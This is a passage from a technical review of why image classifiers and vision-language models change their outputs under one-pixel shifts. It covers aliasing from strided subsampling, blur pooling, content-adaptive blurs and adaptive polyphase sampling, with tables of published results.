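The crop protocol cuts a random square out of the photograph and resizes it to the network's input size, then repeats this with the square moved diagonally by one pixel. The black-border protocol shrinks the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels, places it at a random position on a 224-by-224-pixel black background, and then moves it by one pixel. A third protocol does the same but fills the border with weighted averages of nearby pixels in the photograph, which removes the hard black edge. The fourth leaves the photograph in place and enlarges it by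 one pixel, for example from 100 by 100 to 101 by 101.

Cropping imitates how the networks were trained, but the two crops differ slightly at the edges. Embedding keeps the whole picture in both versions, but the resulting image looks unusual, although some ImageNet photographs do have black borders. The table gives the results for two protocols and five of the networks.

| Network | Top class changed, crop | Top class changed, black border | Mean change in probability, crop | Mean change in probability, black border |
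|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% | 0.038 | 0.060 |
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| ResNet50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% | 0.040 | 0.086 |
| ResNet50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% | 0.058 | 0.093 |
| DenseNet121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% | 0.045 | 0.079 |

The top class changed in up to about 30% of cases, but in only about 6% for the PyTorch networks under the crop protocol, which is much closer to ordinary use.

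Part of the gap comes from the networks themselves. Under the crop protocol, Keras's ResNet50 changed its answer more than twice as often as PyTorch's. The paper doesn't identify the cause, but differences in training and in where each implementation places its strides may contribute.

The protocol accounts for most of the rest. In a photograph shrunk to 100 pixels, the object is much smaller than the network usually saw in training. Azulay and Weiss varied the size of the embedded picture. The more modern networks changed their answer about 30% of the time at sizes near 100 pixels, but only about 10% near 220, where the picture almost fills the frame, so the black border is not the main problem.

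Because nobody chose these shifts to fool the network, even 6% is a rather high rate.

### Why the position of the grid matters

The theoretical explanation is older than modern CNNs. In *Shiftable Multiscale Transforms* (1992), which Azulay and Weiss quote, Simoncelli and colleagues wrote, "We cannot literally expect translation invariance in a system based on convolution and subsampling". The exception is a shift by a multiple of every subsampling factor. Simoncelli and colleagues also defined shiftability, the weaker property introduced earlier, which keeps the total of a subsampled map steady when the input shifts. Azulay and Weiss's proof relies on every kept value having the same total weight in the interpolation.

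An eye detector that responds only at the exact centre of the eye is not shiftable, because stride 2 keeps only the even pixels and loses the response when the eye is centred on an odd one. If the detector instead responds with ½, 1, ½ around the centre, the responses that stride 2 keeps add up to 1 when the eye is on an even pixel and ½ + ½ = 1 when it is on an odd one.

This broader detector is not strictly shiftable, since interpolating between the two kept halves gives ½ at the eye, where the true response is 1. Its total is still steady because, by the folding formula, only the very finest stripes in a map can change it after a single stride of 2. A steady total therefore doesn't require shiftability. The layers in between are more sensitive to shifts because they receive the individual values, and a nonlinear function can turn "1" and "½, ½" into different totals (Azulay and Weiss give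 a counterexample of this kind).

If parts of an object move by different amounts, as when an otter changes its posture, the total still stays the same as long as each detector's response is shiftable and everything in its receptive field moves together. The shiftability condition also applies to later layers. The layers after a stride of s compute the same values as a network that skips the stride, dilates its later filters by a factor of s, and subsamples only at the end. If that dense network's map contains frequencies above the coarse grid's limit before subsampling, the strided network's map is not shiftable, however smooth the features were at the stride.

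In practice, sensitivity to small shifts grows with depth. Azulay and Weiss trained separate classifiers on the feature maps at different depths of three pretrained networks, then repeated the one-pixel crop test. Classifiers trained on early layers changed their answer less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose in deeper layers. Feature maps from one example fit this pattern. In VGG16, the last map was blurred, and its total seemed to stay the same after the shift. In the two more modern networks, the last maps were sharp and showed a response when the object was at one position but none when it was at another.

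The depth result is consistent with aliasing that accumulates through the network, but it doesn't separate aliasing from everything else that changes with depth. For example, an early readout is probably a much poorer classifier than a late one, and a poor classifier's answers can stay the same under small shifts for reasons unrelated to aliasing.

### What random crops teach a network

Because of aliasing, the architecture doesn't guarantee shift invariance, but a network could still learn it. If training pushed the filters towards low frequencies, the feature maps would become shiftable. Random cropping ought to encourage this, since an image is as likely to appear in training as the same image moved by one pixel.

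Azulay and Weiss argue that a network can reach zero training error without full invariance, which would keep its output steady for any pattern. It needs only partial invariance, which covers the training images and others like them. The difference matters because ImageNet's photographs are not varied enough. When the researchers marked the eyes of the dogs in the "Tibetan terrier" category, they found that almost every picture was a close-up with the face in the centre. They call this tendency the photographer's bias, and they found biases in position and size across the dataset.

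They tested the idea by scoring how typical each test image was. The score compares an image with its 10 nearest neighbours in the training set, using the features just before ResNet50's final layer. The chance that a one-pixel shift changed the answer was close to zero for the most typical images and, even under the crop protocol, approached 30% for the least typical. The three networks tested had very similar curves, as expected if an image's sensitivity to shifts depends more on the shared training set than on the network's design.

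Near-ties between classes may well explain part of why small shifts change the answer more often for atypical images. Unusual images are hard to classify, so two classes may have nearly equal probabilities, and any small disturbance can then swap their order. But near-ties alone should produce small changes in probability, and the mean change in probability also rose for atypical images. A network's confidence predicted its sensitivity too, though apparently less well than typicality did.

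Engstrom and colleagues had shown that training on shrunken, shifted pictures with black backgrounds made networks' predictions more stable on such pictures. Azulay and Weiss compared ResNet50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, with pictures shrunk onto a black background, and with pictures enlarged and cropped. Each kind of augmentation helped mainly within the range of sizes used in training. They saw no sign that the networks had learned invariance in general.

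In the most informative experiment, Azulay and Weiss trained two AlexNet-style networks on CIFAR-10, one with subsampling and one without. Both reached about 80% accuracy, and the one without subsampling was perfectly invariant to shifts, even for images shrunk to sizes not in its training data and placed on a black background. So a narrow training set cannot cause the failure by itself. Subsampling makes the failure possible, and the training data seem to determine which images the network learns to compensate for. If so, the failure depends on both causes together, and the 30% cannot meaningfully be split between them.

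The experiment's result doesn't carry over directly to a moving camera, because CIFAR-10 images are tiny and the black border keeps all the content in the frame. Removing every stride would also take too much computation at full size, since the 50-layer ResNet's last grid would have 224 by 224 positions instead of 7 by 7, or 1,024 times as many. Repairs that need less computation had only partly worked by then. Networks that blur before subsampling still failed on atypical images when Azulay and Weiss retested them.

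They also suspect that full invariance could lower accuracy on photographs with a strong bias, presumably because the network could no longer use an object's usual position and size as clues. In 2019 Azulay and Weiss concluded that nobody had yet achieved invariance to small transformations while keeping accuracy high.

### Newer classifiers

One hope was that much larger training sets would remove this sensitivity, since few images would then be atypical. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested this on models that included ConvNeXt, a newer kind of CNN; open-CLIP, trained on two billion pairs of images and captions; and DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from images without labels. They resized 1,000 ImageNet photographs to 256 by 256 pixels, took a 224-pixel crop of each and moved the crop by one pixel. They used only photographs in which the object stays within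 every possible crop.

They recorded whether a shift changed the predicted label. They also used the model's internal description of the image to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class, and checked whether the shift changed which picture was most similar. They measured both outcomes for a random shift and for the worst shift that an adversary could choose.

| Model | Label changes, random shift | Label changes, worst shift | Nearest picture changes, random shift | Nearest picture changes, worst shift |
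|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 24.0% | 53.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 13.7% | 34.4% |
| open-CLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 18.0% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

The paper's headline figure, that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the representation for about 40% of images in leading models, comes from the last column, which is the strictest of the four tests. Two terriers in a pool of 1,300 pictures of the same class can be almost equally close to the query, so a very small change may be enough to reverse which one is closer. The result matters for image search and for other systems built on these representations, but it doesn't mean that the models misclassify 40% of shifted images.

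Under a random shift, ResNet50 changed its label for 5.5% of images, close to the 6.1% that Azulay and Weiss had measured for PyTorch's version. The best newer models more than halved that rate. Scale alone does not seem to explain the improvement, because ConvNeXt-L, trained only on ImageNet, was as steady as DINOv2, while open-CLIP was no better than ResNet50. The open-CLIP comparison is loose because its labels came from a nearest-neighbour rule. Larger shifts still changed more labels. At nine pixels, DINOv2 changed its label for 4.1% of images under a random shift and 15.8% under the worst one.

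Vision transformers also subsample, even though they have no strided pooling layers. A standard vision transformer turns each square patch of the image into a list of numbers, and *Alias-Free ViT* points out that this is the same as a convolution whose stride equals the patch width. With 16-pixel patches, this subsampling can mix 256 frequencies into one. In that paper's tests, a random circular shift changed the predicted label for 8.6% of images in a small version of XCiT, a transformer that creates its patches with several strided convolutions, and for 16.3% in an even smaller version. An adversary choosing any circular shift of up to six pixels in each direction lowered the small version's accuracy from 82.0% to 70.9%.

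### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer written questions about images. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, shifted images left or right by 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels, with pixels pushed off one edge reappearing at the opposite edge, and checked whether the answer changed. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, ran a similar test on a newer model, Qwen3-VL-2B, with a different set of questions.

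| Model | Answers changed, per shift | Images with at least one changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 11% |
| InternVL | 5% | 14% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 6.2% | 16.8% |

These shifts are larger than one pixel and wrap around the edge, so the rates can't be compared with those for ImageNet crops. The figures for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since superseded, come from only 560 images. Hosted models can also give different answers to the same request, which may account for some of the changes in their answers.

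The failures were concentrated in certain images. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 17% of images had at least one of eight shifts change the answer, compared with about 39% if each shift had an independent 6% chance of doing so. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that answers tended to be more stable when the model was more confident, and that answers that stayed the same under every visual change in their study were correct more often (88%, against 79% overall). Sensitivity also varied with the type of question. On one benchmark, shifts affected 31% of the images with counting questions but 14% of those with questions about the scene as a whole.

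But uncertainty can't be the whole explanation. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its answer about whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies after a two-pixel shift, and its probabilities varied widely from one shift to the next instead of staying near one half.

Average accuracy barely reflects these changes because gains and losses mostly cancel out. In 27,944 trials with shifted images, Wani and colleagues counted 694 answers that went from right to wrong and 618 that went from wrong to right, a net loss of about a quarter of a percentage point. *SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026) reports that accuracy on otherwise unaltered images stayed comparatively stable under small circular shifts in three models, including the recent Qwen3.5-4B and InternVL3.5-4B. Many individual answers could still have changed in both directions.

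The patch grid is a plausible cause here too. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) tested how well the contents of a grid of cells could be recovered from a frozen vision encoder, the part of the model that processes the image. Cells inside a single 16-pixel patch were recovered more accurately than cells split between patches, so two grids of nearly the same density could give quite different results. The experiment varied cell size and did not shift the image, but a shift also changes which details cross a patch boundary.

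Larger models were not steadier in the families that Wani and colleagues compared. Across all alterations combined, the share of images with at least one changed answer rose from 38% to 48% between the 2-billion- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, and from 47% to 67% between the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. These totals are only weak evidence about shifts because they include rotations and misleading text pasted onto the picture, and models that read text better may be more easily misled by it.

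## Blurring before subsampling

Signal-processing textbooks recommend blurring a signal just before subsampling it. This takes far less computation than removing every stride, but few classifiers did it in 2019. Researchers saw average pooling, which blurs, and max pooling as alternatives. Zhang also says that simply inserting a low-pass filter into a deep network makes it less accurate. His method, blur pooling, keeps the max pooling or strided convolution and adds a blur directly before the subsampling.

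### Where the blur goes

In max pooling, only the subsampling step depends on the grid, so Zhang puts the blur directly before it:

MaxPool_{k,s} → Subsample_s ∘ Blur_m ∘ Max_k

The operations on the right run from right to left. The pooling window has width k, the stride is s and the blur has width m. A single layer, BlurPool, can combine the blur and the subsampling by computing blurred values only at the positions it keeps.

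The table shows max pooling of Zhang's example row with and without the blur. Here the blur replaces each value with a weighted average of itself (½) and its two neighbours (¼ each), and the row wraps round at the ends.

| Step | Original row | Row shifted by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Maximum of each value and its right-hand neighbour | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
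| Stride 2 without a blur | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Blur | .5, .75, 1, .75, .5, .75, 1, .75 | .75, 1, .75, .5, .75, 1, .75, .5 |
| Stride 2 after the blur | .5, 1, .5, 1 | .75, .75, .75, .75 |

Without the blur, the shift doubles the output's total from 2 to 4 and changes single values by as much as 1. With the blur, the total stays at 3 and no value changes by more than 0.25. The two blurred outputs still differ, so a later layer could respond differently to them.

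A strided convolution usually comes before a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. In Zhang's version the convolution runs at stride 1, the ReLU follows, and BlurPool then does the shrinking:

ReLU ∘ Conv_{k,s} → BlurPool_{m,s} ∘ ReLU ∘ Conv_{k,1}

BlurPool replaces average pooling outright, with a smoother blur in place of the plain average.

The order of blurring and taking the maximum has a small effect. When Zhang blurred before taking the maximum rather than after, the accuracy of a VGG network with a seven-value kernel fell from 93.2% to 92.6% on CIFAR-10, and the network became slightly less consistent. Taking the maximum creates new sharp edges, which an earlier blur cannot remove.

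The blur takes little computation. In a 13-layer VGG on CIFAR-10, taking the maximum at every position and blurring with the seven-value kernel lengthened a forward pass by 12.3%. Converting a strided convolution adds more computation because the convolution then has to run at every position. For this reason, Zhang did not add a blur to the first strided convolution in ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet-v2, or to AlexNet's first layer, which has a stride of 4. His ResNet-50 blurs before four of its five reductions but not before the one nearest the image, and later blurs cannot undo aliasing from that layer.

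### What the kernels let through

Zhang's main experiments use three kernels, each divided by the sum of its weights:

- [1, 1], a plain average of two neighbours;
- [1, 2, 1], the kernel in the table above;
- [1, 4, 6, 4, 1], which image-processing software has long used to build stacks of progressively smaller pictures.

For images, he takes the outer product of the kernel with itself, so [1, 2, 1] becomes a 3-by-3 grid with the largest weight in the centre.

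A kernel's frequency response is the factor by which it multiplies the amplitude of each wave. Let ω be the angle through which a wave advances from one pixel to the next, so that ω is π for the finest possible stripes and π/2 at the new Nyquist frequency after a stride of 2. The kernel [1, 1], scaled to sum to 1, averages two copies of the wave that are out of step by ω, which multiplies the amplitude by |cos(ω/2)|. Applying [1, 1] twice is equivalent to applying [1, 2, 1], and applying [1, 1] four times is equivalent to applying [1, 4, 6, 4, 1]. The responses of the three kernels, each scaled to sum to 1, are therefore |cos(ω/2)| to the powers 1, 2 and 4.

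| Wave before subsampling | After stride 2 | [1, 1] | [1, 2, 1] | [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cycle in 8 pixels | represented correctly | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| One cycle in 4 pixels | exactly at the new limit | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Three cycles in 8 pixels | looks like one cycle in 8 pixels | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| One cycle in 2 pixels | looks like uniform shading | 0 | 0 | 0 |

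All three kernels remove the finest stripes, which is why the two totals in the worked example agree. The remaining difference in that example comes from a wave with one cycle in four pixels, which [1, 2, 1] reduces to half strength. With [1, 4, 6, 4, 1], the first output would be .625, .875, .625, .875, and the second would stay at .75. All three kernels reduce aliasing but don't eliminate it, because waves just above the new limit pass at almost the same strength as waves exactly at it.

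A stronger kernel also removes more of the detail that the coarse grid could have represented. The five-value kernel reduces the amplitude of a wave with one cycle in eight pixels by 27%, although that wave would have survived stride 2 intact. In a separate test on a network that generates pictures of building façades, Zhang found that the pictures stayed good with [1, 2, 1] but lost quality with wider kernels. An ideal filter would keep all frequencies below the limit and remove all those above it, but Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) point out in *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* that such a filter has to be as wide as its input, which is far wider than the filters in modern networks.

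### Results on ImageNet

Zhang retrained several well-known networks with blur pooling and measured accuracy and shift consistency on ImageNet. The table gives a selection.

| Network | Kernel | Accuracy | Shift consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 76.16% | 89.20% |
| ResNet-50 | [1, 1] | 76.81% | 89.96% |
| ResNet-50 | [1, 2, 1] | 76.83% | 90.91% |
| ResNet-50 | [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] | 77.04% | 91.31% |
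| ResNet-101 | none | 77.37% | 89.81% |
| ResNet-101 | [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] | 77.92% | 91.74% |
| ResNet-18 | none | 69.74% | 85.11% |
| ResNet-18 | [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] | 71.38% | 88.25% |
| AlexNet | none | 56.55% | 78.18% |
| AlexNet | [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] | 56.58% | 82.51% |
| MobileNet-v2 | none | 71.88% | 86.50% |
| MobileNet-v2 | [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] | 72.50% | 87.79% |

The three kernels raised ResNet-50's consistency by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 percentage points and its accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9. Doubling the number of layers, from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101, added 1.2 points of accuracy but only 0.6 points of consistency. Every kernel improved both measures in every network Zhang tested.

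Blur pooling leaves most disagreements between shifted crops in place. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies two shifted crops of the same photograph differently in 10.8% of cases. Blur pooling with the strongest kernel lowers this to 8.7%, a reduction of about a fifth. In the other networks, the reduction ranged from roughly a tenth to a fifth.

The rise in accuracy was surprising because blurring discards information. Zhang suggests that the blur acts as regularisation, a constraint that stops a network from fitting chance patterns in its training set. His blurred networks also learned smoother filters in their ordinary convolutional layers. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose a more specific mechanism: without the blur, a network either learns to rely on false patterns or misses useful ones that aliasing has corrupted. There is no direct evidence for either explanation, though both fit the results.

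Zhang also tested ResNet-50 on two collections of altered ImageNet photographs. One of them, ImageNet-C, contains 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, fog and JPEG compression. With the five-value kernel, the average error fell from 60.6% to 58.1%, and 13 of the 15 corruptions caused fewer errors. The largest relative reductions in error, about 8% each, were for JPEG compression and pixelation, while the error for motion blur and elastic distortion hardly changed.

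ImageNet-P consists of short clips in which a single photograph changes slightly from frame to frame. The score is the rate at which the predicted label changes between consecutive frames, and blur pooling lowered it from 7.9% to 6.9%. On clips where the photograph moves sideways, the rate fell from 4.9% to 3.8%. The label also changed less often under rotation, scaling and noise, but slightly more often when the brightness changed.

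These alterations are not chosen to fool a particular network, so the results don't show whether blur pooling protects against adversarial examples. Zhang left that question to later work, but he did test an adversary that could only pick the worst shift, and networks with blur pooling resisted it better on CIFAR-10.

### The retest with one-pixel shifts

Azulay and Weiss ran their one-pixel tests on versions of three modern networks that blur with Zhang's five-value kernel before subsampling. Under the black-border protocol, the predictions of these networks changed about 15% of the time, compared with 18% to 20% for the PyTorch networks without blurring. Under the crop protocol, the blurred networks' predictions were stable on typical images, but the chance of a change reached 20% on the least typical ones, compared with nearly 30% for ordinary networks.

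Azulay and Weiss call the effect of blurring relatively small, while Zhang presents it as a clear improvement. Their measurements agree quite well, since a fall from 18–20% to about 15% is again a reduction of roughly a fifth. But Zhang compares the blurred network with the original network, and Azulay and Weiss compare it with one that gives the same answer wherever a pattern appears.

Their explanation is that a blur guarantees the same total after a shift only if the later layers are linear. In their example, a row contains a single 1 among zeros, first in the fourth place and then in the third. Blurring with 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 (without dividing by 16) and keeping every second value gives 0, 4, 4, 0 in the first case and 1, 6, 1, 0 in the second. Both rows add up to 8, but a ReLU with a threshold of 5 turns the first row into zeros and lets the 6 in the second produce a response. Whether this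 happens in practice depends on the network's learned weights and thresholds, so adding a blur doesn't rule it out.

Other weaknesses probably contribute, since the kernels let through part of the band just above the new limit and the first strided convolution has no blur. Image borders are also a cause, unrelated to aliasing. Work by Kayhan and colleagues, cited in *Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function* (Hossain, Teng and colleagues, 2021), shows that convolutional filters can use border effects to detect where an object is. Neither Zhang nor Azulay and Weiss measured how much each cause contributes. The strong dependence on typical images suggests that training still hides much of the remaining sensitivity, as it does in ordinary networks.

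### Blurring only where a network cannot learn to

Vasconcelos, Larochelle and colleagues (2020), in *An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks*, argued that fixed blur filters are most useful where a network cannot learn to blur. The strided shortcuts in a ResNet cannot learn to blur because their filters are 1×1, while the 7×7 filters in its first convolution are wide enough to do so.

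The 2021 paper turns this argument into a procedure. From each subsampling step, the designer traces the network back to the last nonlinear function or the last point where a shortcut rejoined the main path, because both can introduce high frequencies. Only the layers between that point and the subsampling step can remove those frequencies before subsampling. If their filters are too narrow to do so, the designer adds a fixed blur.

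To test the idea, the researchers added blurs to one part of a ResNet-50 at a time. The table shows ImageNet accuracy, averaged over three training runs, with a three-value blur after the listed layers.

| Layers with a blur | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76.49% |
| Strided shortcuts | 77.15% |
| Strided convolutions in the main path | 76.88% |
| Max pooling | 76.56% |
| First convolution | 76.10% |
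| All convolutional layers | 73.91% |

Blurring the shortcuts improved accuracy most, as the argument predicts, while blurring at the first convolution reduced it. Blurring the shortcuts, the strided convolutions in the main path and the max pooling together gave an accuracy of 77.47%. Blurring everywhere reduced accuracy, to about 61% with seven-value kernels before and after every convolution. This may help explain the earlier disappointing results with low-pass filters that Zhang mentions.

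It is less certain that the shortcuts improved because of reduced aliasing. A blur before or after a strided 1×1 convolution also brings in values from positions that the stride would otherwise skip, and the network might gain simply from this extra information. For the other strided layers, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested a related possibility by moving the subsampling ahead of the trainable filter, so that the filter covered a wider area of the image. This gave lower accuracy than placing the blur after the filter. The test does not apply to 1×1 filters, so the question remains open for the layers with the largest gain.

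EfficientNet-B0, whose layout came from an automated search, provides some support for the aliasing account. Its strided blocks have 3×3 filters and no shortcuts, so every downsampling step after the first convolution has a filter that could learn to blur. Adding fixed blurs raised its accuracy only slightly, from 76.40% to 76.65%.

The gain from blurring also depends on how the network is trained. Training ResNet-50 for 180 passes through the data instead of 90 reduced the gain from about 1 point to 0.4. With random distortions added to the training images, blurring raised accuracy by 1.1 points (from 77.32% to 78.45%), even though the distortions alone had not improved it.

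Vasconcelos and colleagues also claim better results than Zhang with fewer filters. They report a score of 70.0 on ImageNet-C, compared with his 73.4. Lower scores are better, and AlexNet's errors are set to 100. But their unmodified ResNet-50, which was trained for longer, scored 71.2. Zhang's unmodified network scored 76.4, so his blur lowered the score by 3 points. So most of the gap between the two methods seems to come from differences in training.

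The two methods also order their steps differently, with Zhang blurring and subsampling after the ReLU and Vasconcelos and colleagues doing so before it. They argue that the high frequencies a ReLU creates do no harm until the next subsampling step, so removing them immediately wastes information. But the example with a threshold of 5 also applies the ReLU after subsampling, as their design does. Their order could therefore improve accuracy but reduce shift consistency. They compared placements by accuracy, not shift consistency, so their experiments don't show whether it does.

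### Blurs that depend on content or depth

A fixed kernel blurs every part of a feature map equally, although leaves in the background may need a strong blur and a smooth sky hardly any. One response is to learn the kernel during training. Zhang tried this on CIFAR-10, starting from his fixed kernels and letting their weights change while keeping them symmetrical. Accuracy held steady, but consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3% for the five-value kernel. Training rewards correct answers but doesn't directly reward keeping the blur.

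*Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) makes the blur kernel depend on the image. A small convolutional block uses the feature map to predict a separate set of weights for every position. Channels can also need different kernels, since some respond to edges and others to patches of colour. Predicting a kernel for each channel would take too much computation, so the method divides the channels into eight groups and predicts one kernel per group at each position.

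A final step makes the weights positive and scales them to add up to 1. This prevents a kernel from amplifying any frequency in a uniform region, but it doesn't force the kernel to blur. A kernel with all its weight in the centre meets both conditions and leaves the map unchanged. In Zou and colleagues' examples, the network did learn to blur detailed areas more than smooth ones.

They compared the method with Zhang's on ResNet-101, training all versions the same way. The last column gives accuracy on frames from ImageNet VID, a video dataset not used in training.

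| Blur | Accuracy | Shift consistency | Accuracy on video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7% | 90.6% | 67.6% |
| Fixed, 3×3 | 78.4% | 91.6% | 68.8% |
| Content-dependent, 3×3 | 79.0% | 91.8% | 69.9% |
| Fixed, 5×5 | 77.7% | 91.8% | 67.0% |
| Content-dependent, 5×5 | 78.6% | 92.2% | 69.1% |

Compared with a fixed blur of the same size, the content-dependent blur added 0.6 to 0.9 points of accuracy but only 0.2 to 0.4 points of consistency. It largely avoided the loss of useful detail that cancelled the accuracy gain from the fixed 5×5 blur. It was slower, however, taking 6.4 milliseconds per image instead of 4.3.

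In experiments with a smaller ResNet-18, adapting the blur kernel improved consistency only when the kernel could vary by position. Consistency was 79.1% without any blur and 79.8% with the fixed blur. Predicting a single kernel for the whole image gave 78.7%, while predicting a separate kernel for each position gave 80.3%. Adding the channel groups raised it to 80.9%.

Hossain and colleagues object that using a different kernel at each position takes a lot of computation and can overfit to photographers' tendency to centre their subjects. The video results don't show such overfitting, but subjects may often be central in videos too.

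Their alternative varies the blur only with depth. In three networks, they found that deeper feature maps contained a larger share of high-frequency energy, which suggests that later reductions need stronger blurs. Each reduction therefore gets one Gaussian (bell-shaped) kernel. The network learns the kernel's width σ, which must increase from each reduction to the next. This constraint pushes the kernels towards blurring, which nothing did when Zhang let his kernels change freely.

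The range of possible blurs is narrow, however, because every kernel covers only 3 by 3 values. As σ grows, the kernel approaches a plain average of three neighbouring values in each direction, which still passes a third of a wave's amplitude at the new Nyquist frequency. Zhang's fixed five-value kernel passes a quarter. Hossain and colleagues report improvements under shifts, corruptions and adversarial attacks, but their method combines the depth-dependent blur with a new activation function designed to limit aliasing, so these main results do not isolate the benefit of increasing the blur with depth.

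### Use in later designs

In 2021 Vasconcelos and colleagues recommended anti-aliasing filters as a standard component of convolutional networks. It is unclear how many designers have followed this advice. The standard vision transformer has no separate blurring step before it samples the image in patches, and in 2025 *Alias-Free ViT* still treated anti-aliasing as a modification of that design. Developers of leading commercial models publish few details of their vision encoders, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether they filter before subsampling.

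Blurring is also used outside classification. Zhang mentions StyleGAN, an image generator whose discriminator (the part that classifies pictures as real or generated) blurs before it downsamples. Ghildyal and Liu used BlurPool and several other changes to make the similarity measure LPIPS less sensitive to small shifts. With 256-pixel images, a one-pixel shift reversed the ranking of two pictures in 0.66% of cases, compared with 2.58% for a version retrained without the changes. Agreement with people's judgements was almost the same, at 70.4% with the changes and 70.5% without them.

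## Choosing the sampling grid from the content

Blurring before downsampling makes the possible sampling grids give similar results, but similar values can still fall on opposite sides of a ReLU's threshold. In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) instead let the grid move with the image. Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), has no learned parameters and makes a network exactly invariant to circular shifts by whole pixels, but it doesn't remove aliasing.

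### Keeping the grid with the largest norm

Downsampling a feature map with stride 2 can use any of four sampling grids, because the rows and the columns can each start at an even or an odd position. The values on each grid form a polyphase component. All four components are equally valid small versions of the map, but an ordinary strided layer always keeps the first. Adaptive polyphase sampling (APS) computes the L2 norm of each component (the square root of the sum of its squared values) and keeps the component with the largest norm.

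| Row | Even positions | Odd positions | Stride 2 keeps | APS keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 1 0 2 4 1 0 0 | 3 0 4 0 (norm 5) | 1 2 1 0 (norm 2.45) | 3 0 4 0 | 3 0 4 0 |
| 0 3 1 0 2 4 1 0 (shifted by one) | 0 1 2 1 (norm 2.45) | 3 0 4 0 (norm 5) | 0 1 2 1 | 3 0 4 0 |
| 0 0 3 1 0 2 4 1 (shifted by two) | 0 3 0 4 (norm 5) | 0 1 2 1 (norm 2.45) | 0 3 0 4 | 0 3 0 4 |

With plain stride 2, the total falls from 7 to 4 after the first shift and returns to 7 after the second. With APS it is always 7.

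The norm is computed over all the channels in a map together, so they all use the same grid. In a ResNet, the shortcut uses the grid chosen by the strided layer on the main path, so that both keep the same positions. Any rule that ignores the order of the grids would work in place of the largest norm. Chaman and Dokmanić tried five rules on CIFAR-10, including the smallest norm, and accuracy ranged from 93.9% to 94.1%, about as much as it varied between training runs.

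### Why the match is exact

Let x be a row of even length and x' the same row after a circular shift of one pixel, so that x'(n) = x(n − 1). Then

x'(2n + 1) = x(2n)

x'(2n) = x(2n − 1)

The odd grid of the shifted row holds the values of the original even grid (first line), and its even grid holds those of the original odd grid, shifted circularly by one place (second line). A norm does not depend on the order of the values, so the two norms also swap. APS therefore keeps the same values in the same circular order. A longer shift repeats this step. In an image, the same argument applies to rows and columns, so the four grids only change places.

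A convolution that wraps at the edges shifts its output when its input shifts, and a ReLU preserves the shift because it acts on each value separately. The next APS layer therefore receives a shifted copy of the same feature map. The same holds at each later layer until the final average, which doesn't depend on position. This is true for any weights, and Chaman and Dokmanić found perfect consistency even in untrained networks.

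The argument holds only if the map size is even at every stride. Cropping CIFAR-10 images to 30 pixels, which produces odd-sized maps inside the network, reduced the consistency of a ResNet-18 with APS to 98.13%. A 5×5 blur alone gave 98.02%.

### Shift invariance without freedom from aliasing

APS reduces the row 3 1 3 1 3 1 3 1 to 3 3 3 3, and it gives the same output if the stripes shift by one pixel. The output is stable, but aliasing has turned the stripes into extra brightness, raising the average from 2 to 3. A uniform row of 3s also gives 3 3 3 3, so later layers cannot distinguish the two rows.

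A network's output can also change with a shift when there is no aliasing. Stride 2 does not alias a cosine with one cycle across 16 pixels, but if a ReLU follows, the sum of its outputs changes from 2.41 to 2.61 when the cosine shifts by one pixel. Chaman and Dokmanić use a similar cosine to show that even an ideal low-pass filter before the stride would not make a network shift invariant.

Saha and Gokhale (2024) confuse the two properties in *Improving Shift Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks with Translation Invariant Polyphase Sampling* when they say that APS satisfies the sampling theorem. But Chaman and Dokmanić themselves write that its output contains aliased components whenever the input has high frequencies.

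This is why they recommend a slight blur before APS. APS is already fully consistent under circular shifts, so the blur can't improve consistency, but it reduces aliasing damage in the downsampled map, which may improve accuracy. The gains were modest. On CIFAR-10, a 3×3 blur raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 with APS from 93.97% to 94.53% but lowered that of a ResNet-50 from 94.05% to 93.80%.

### Circular shifts and ordinary crops

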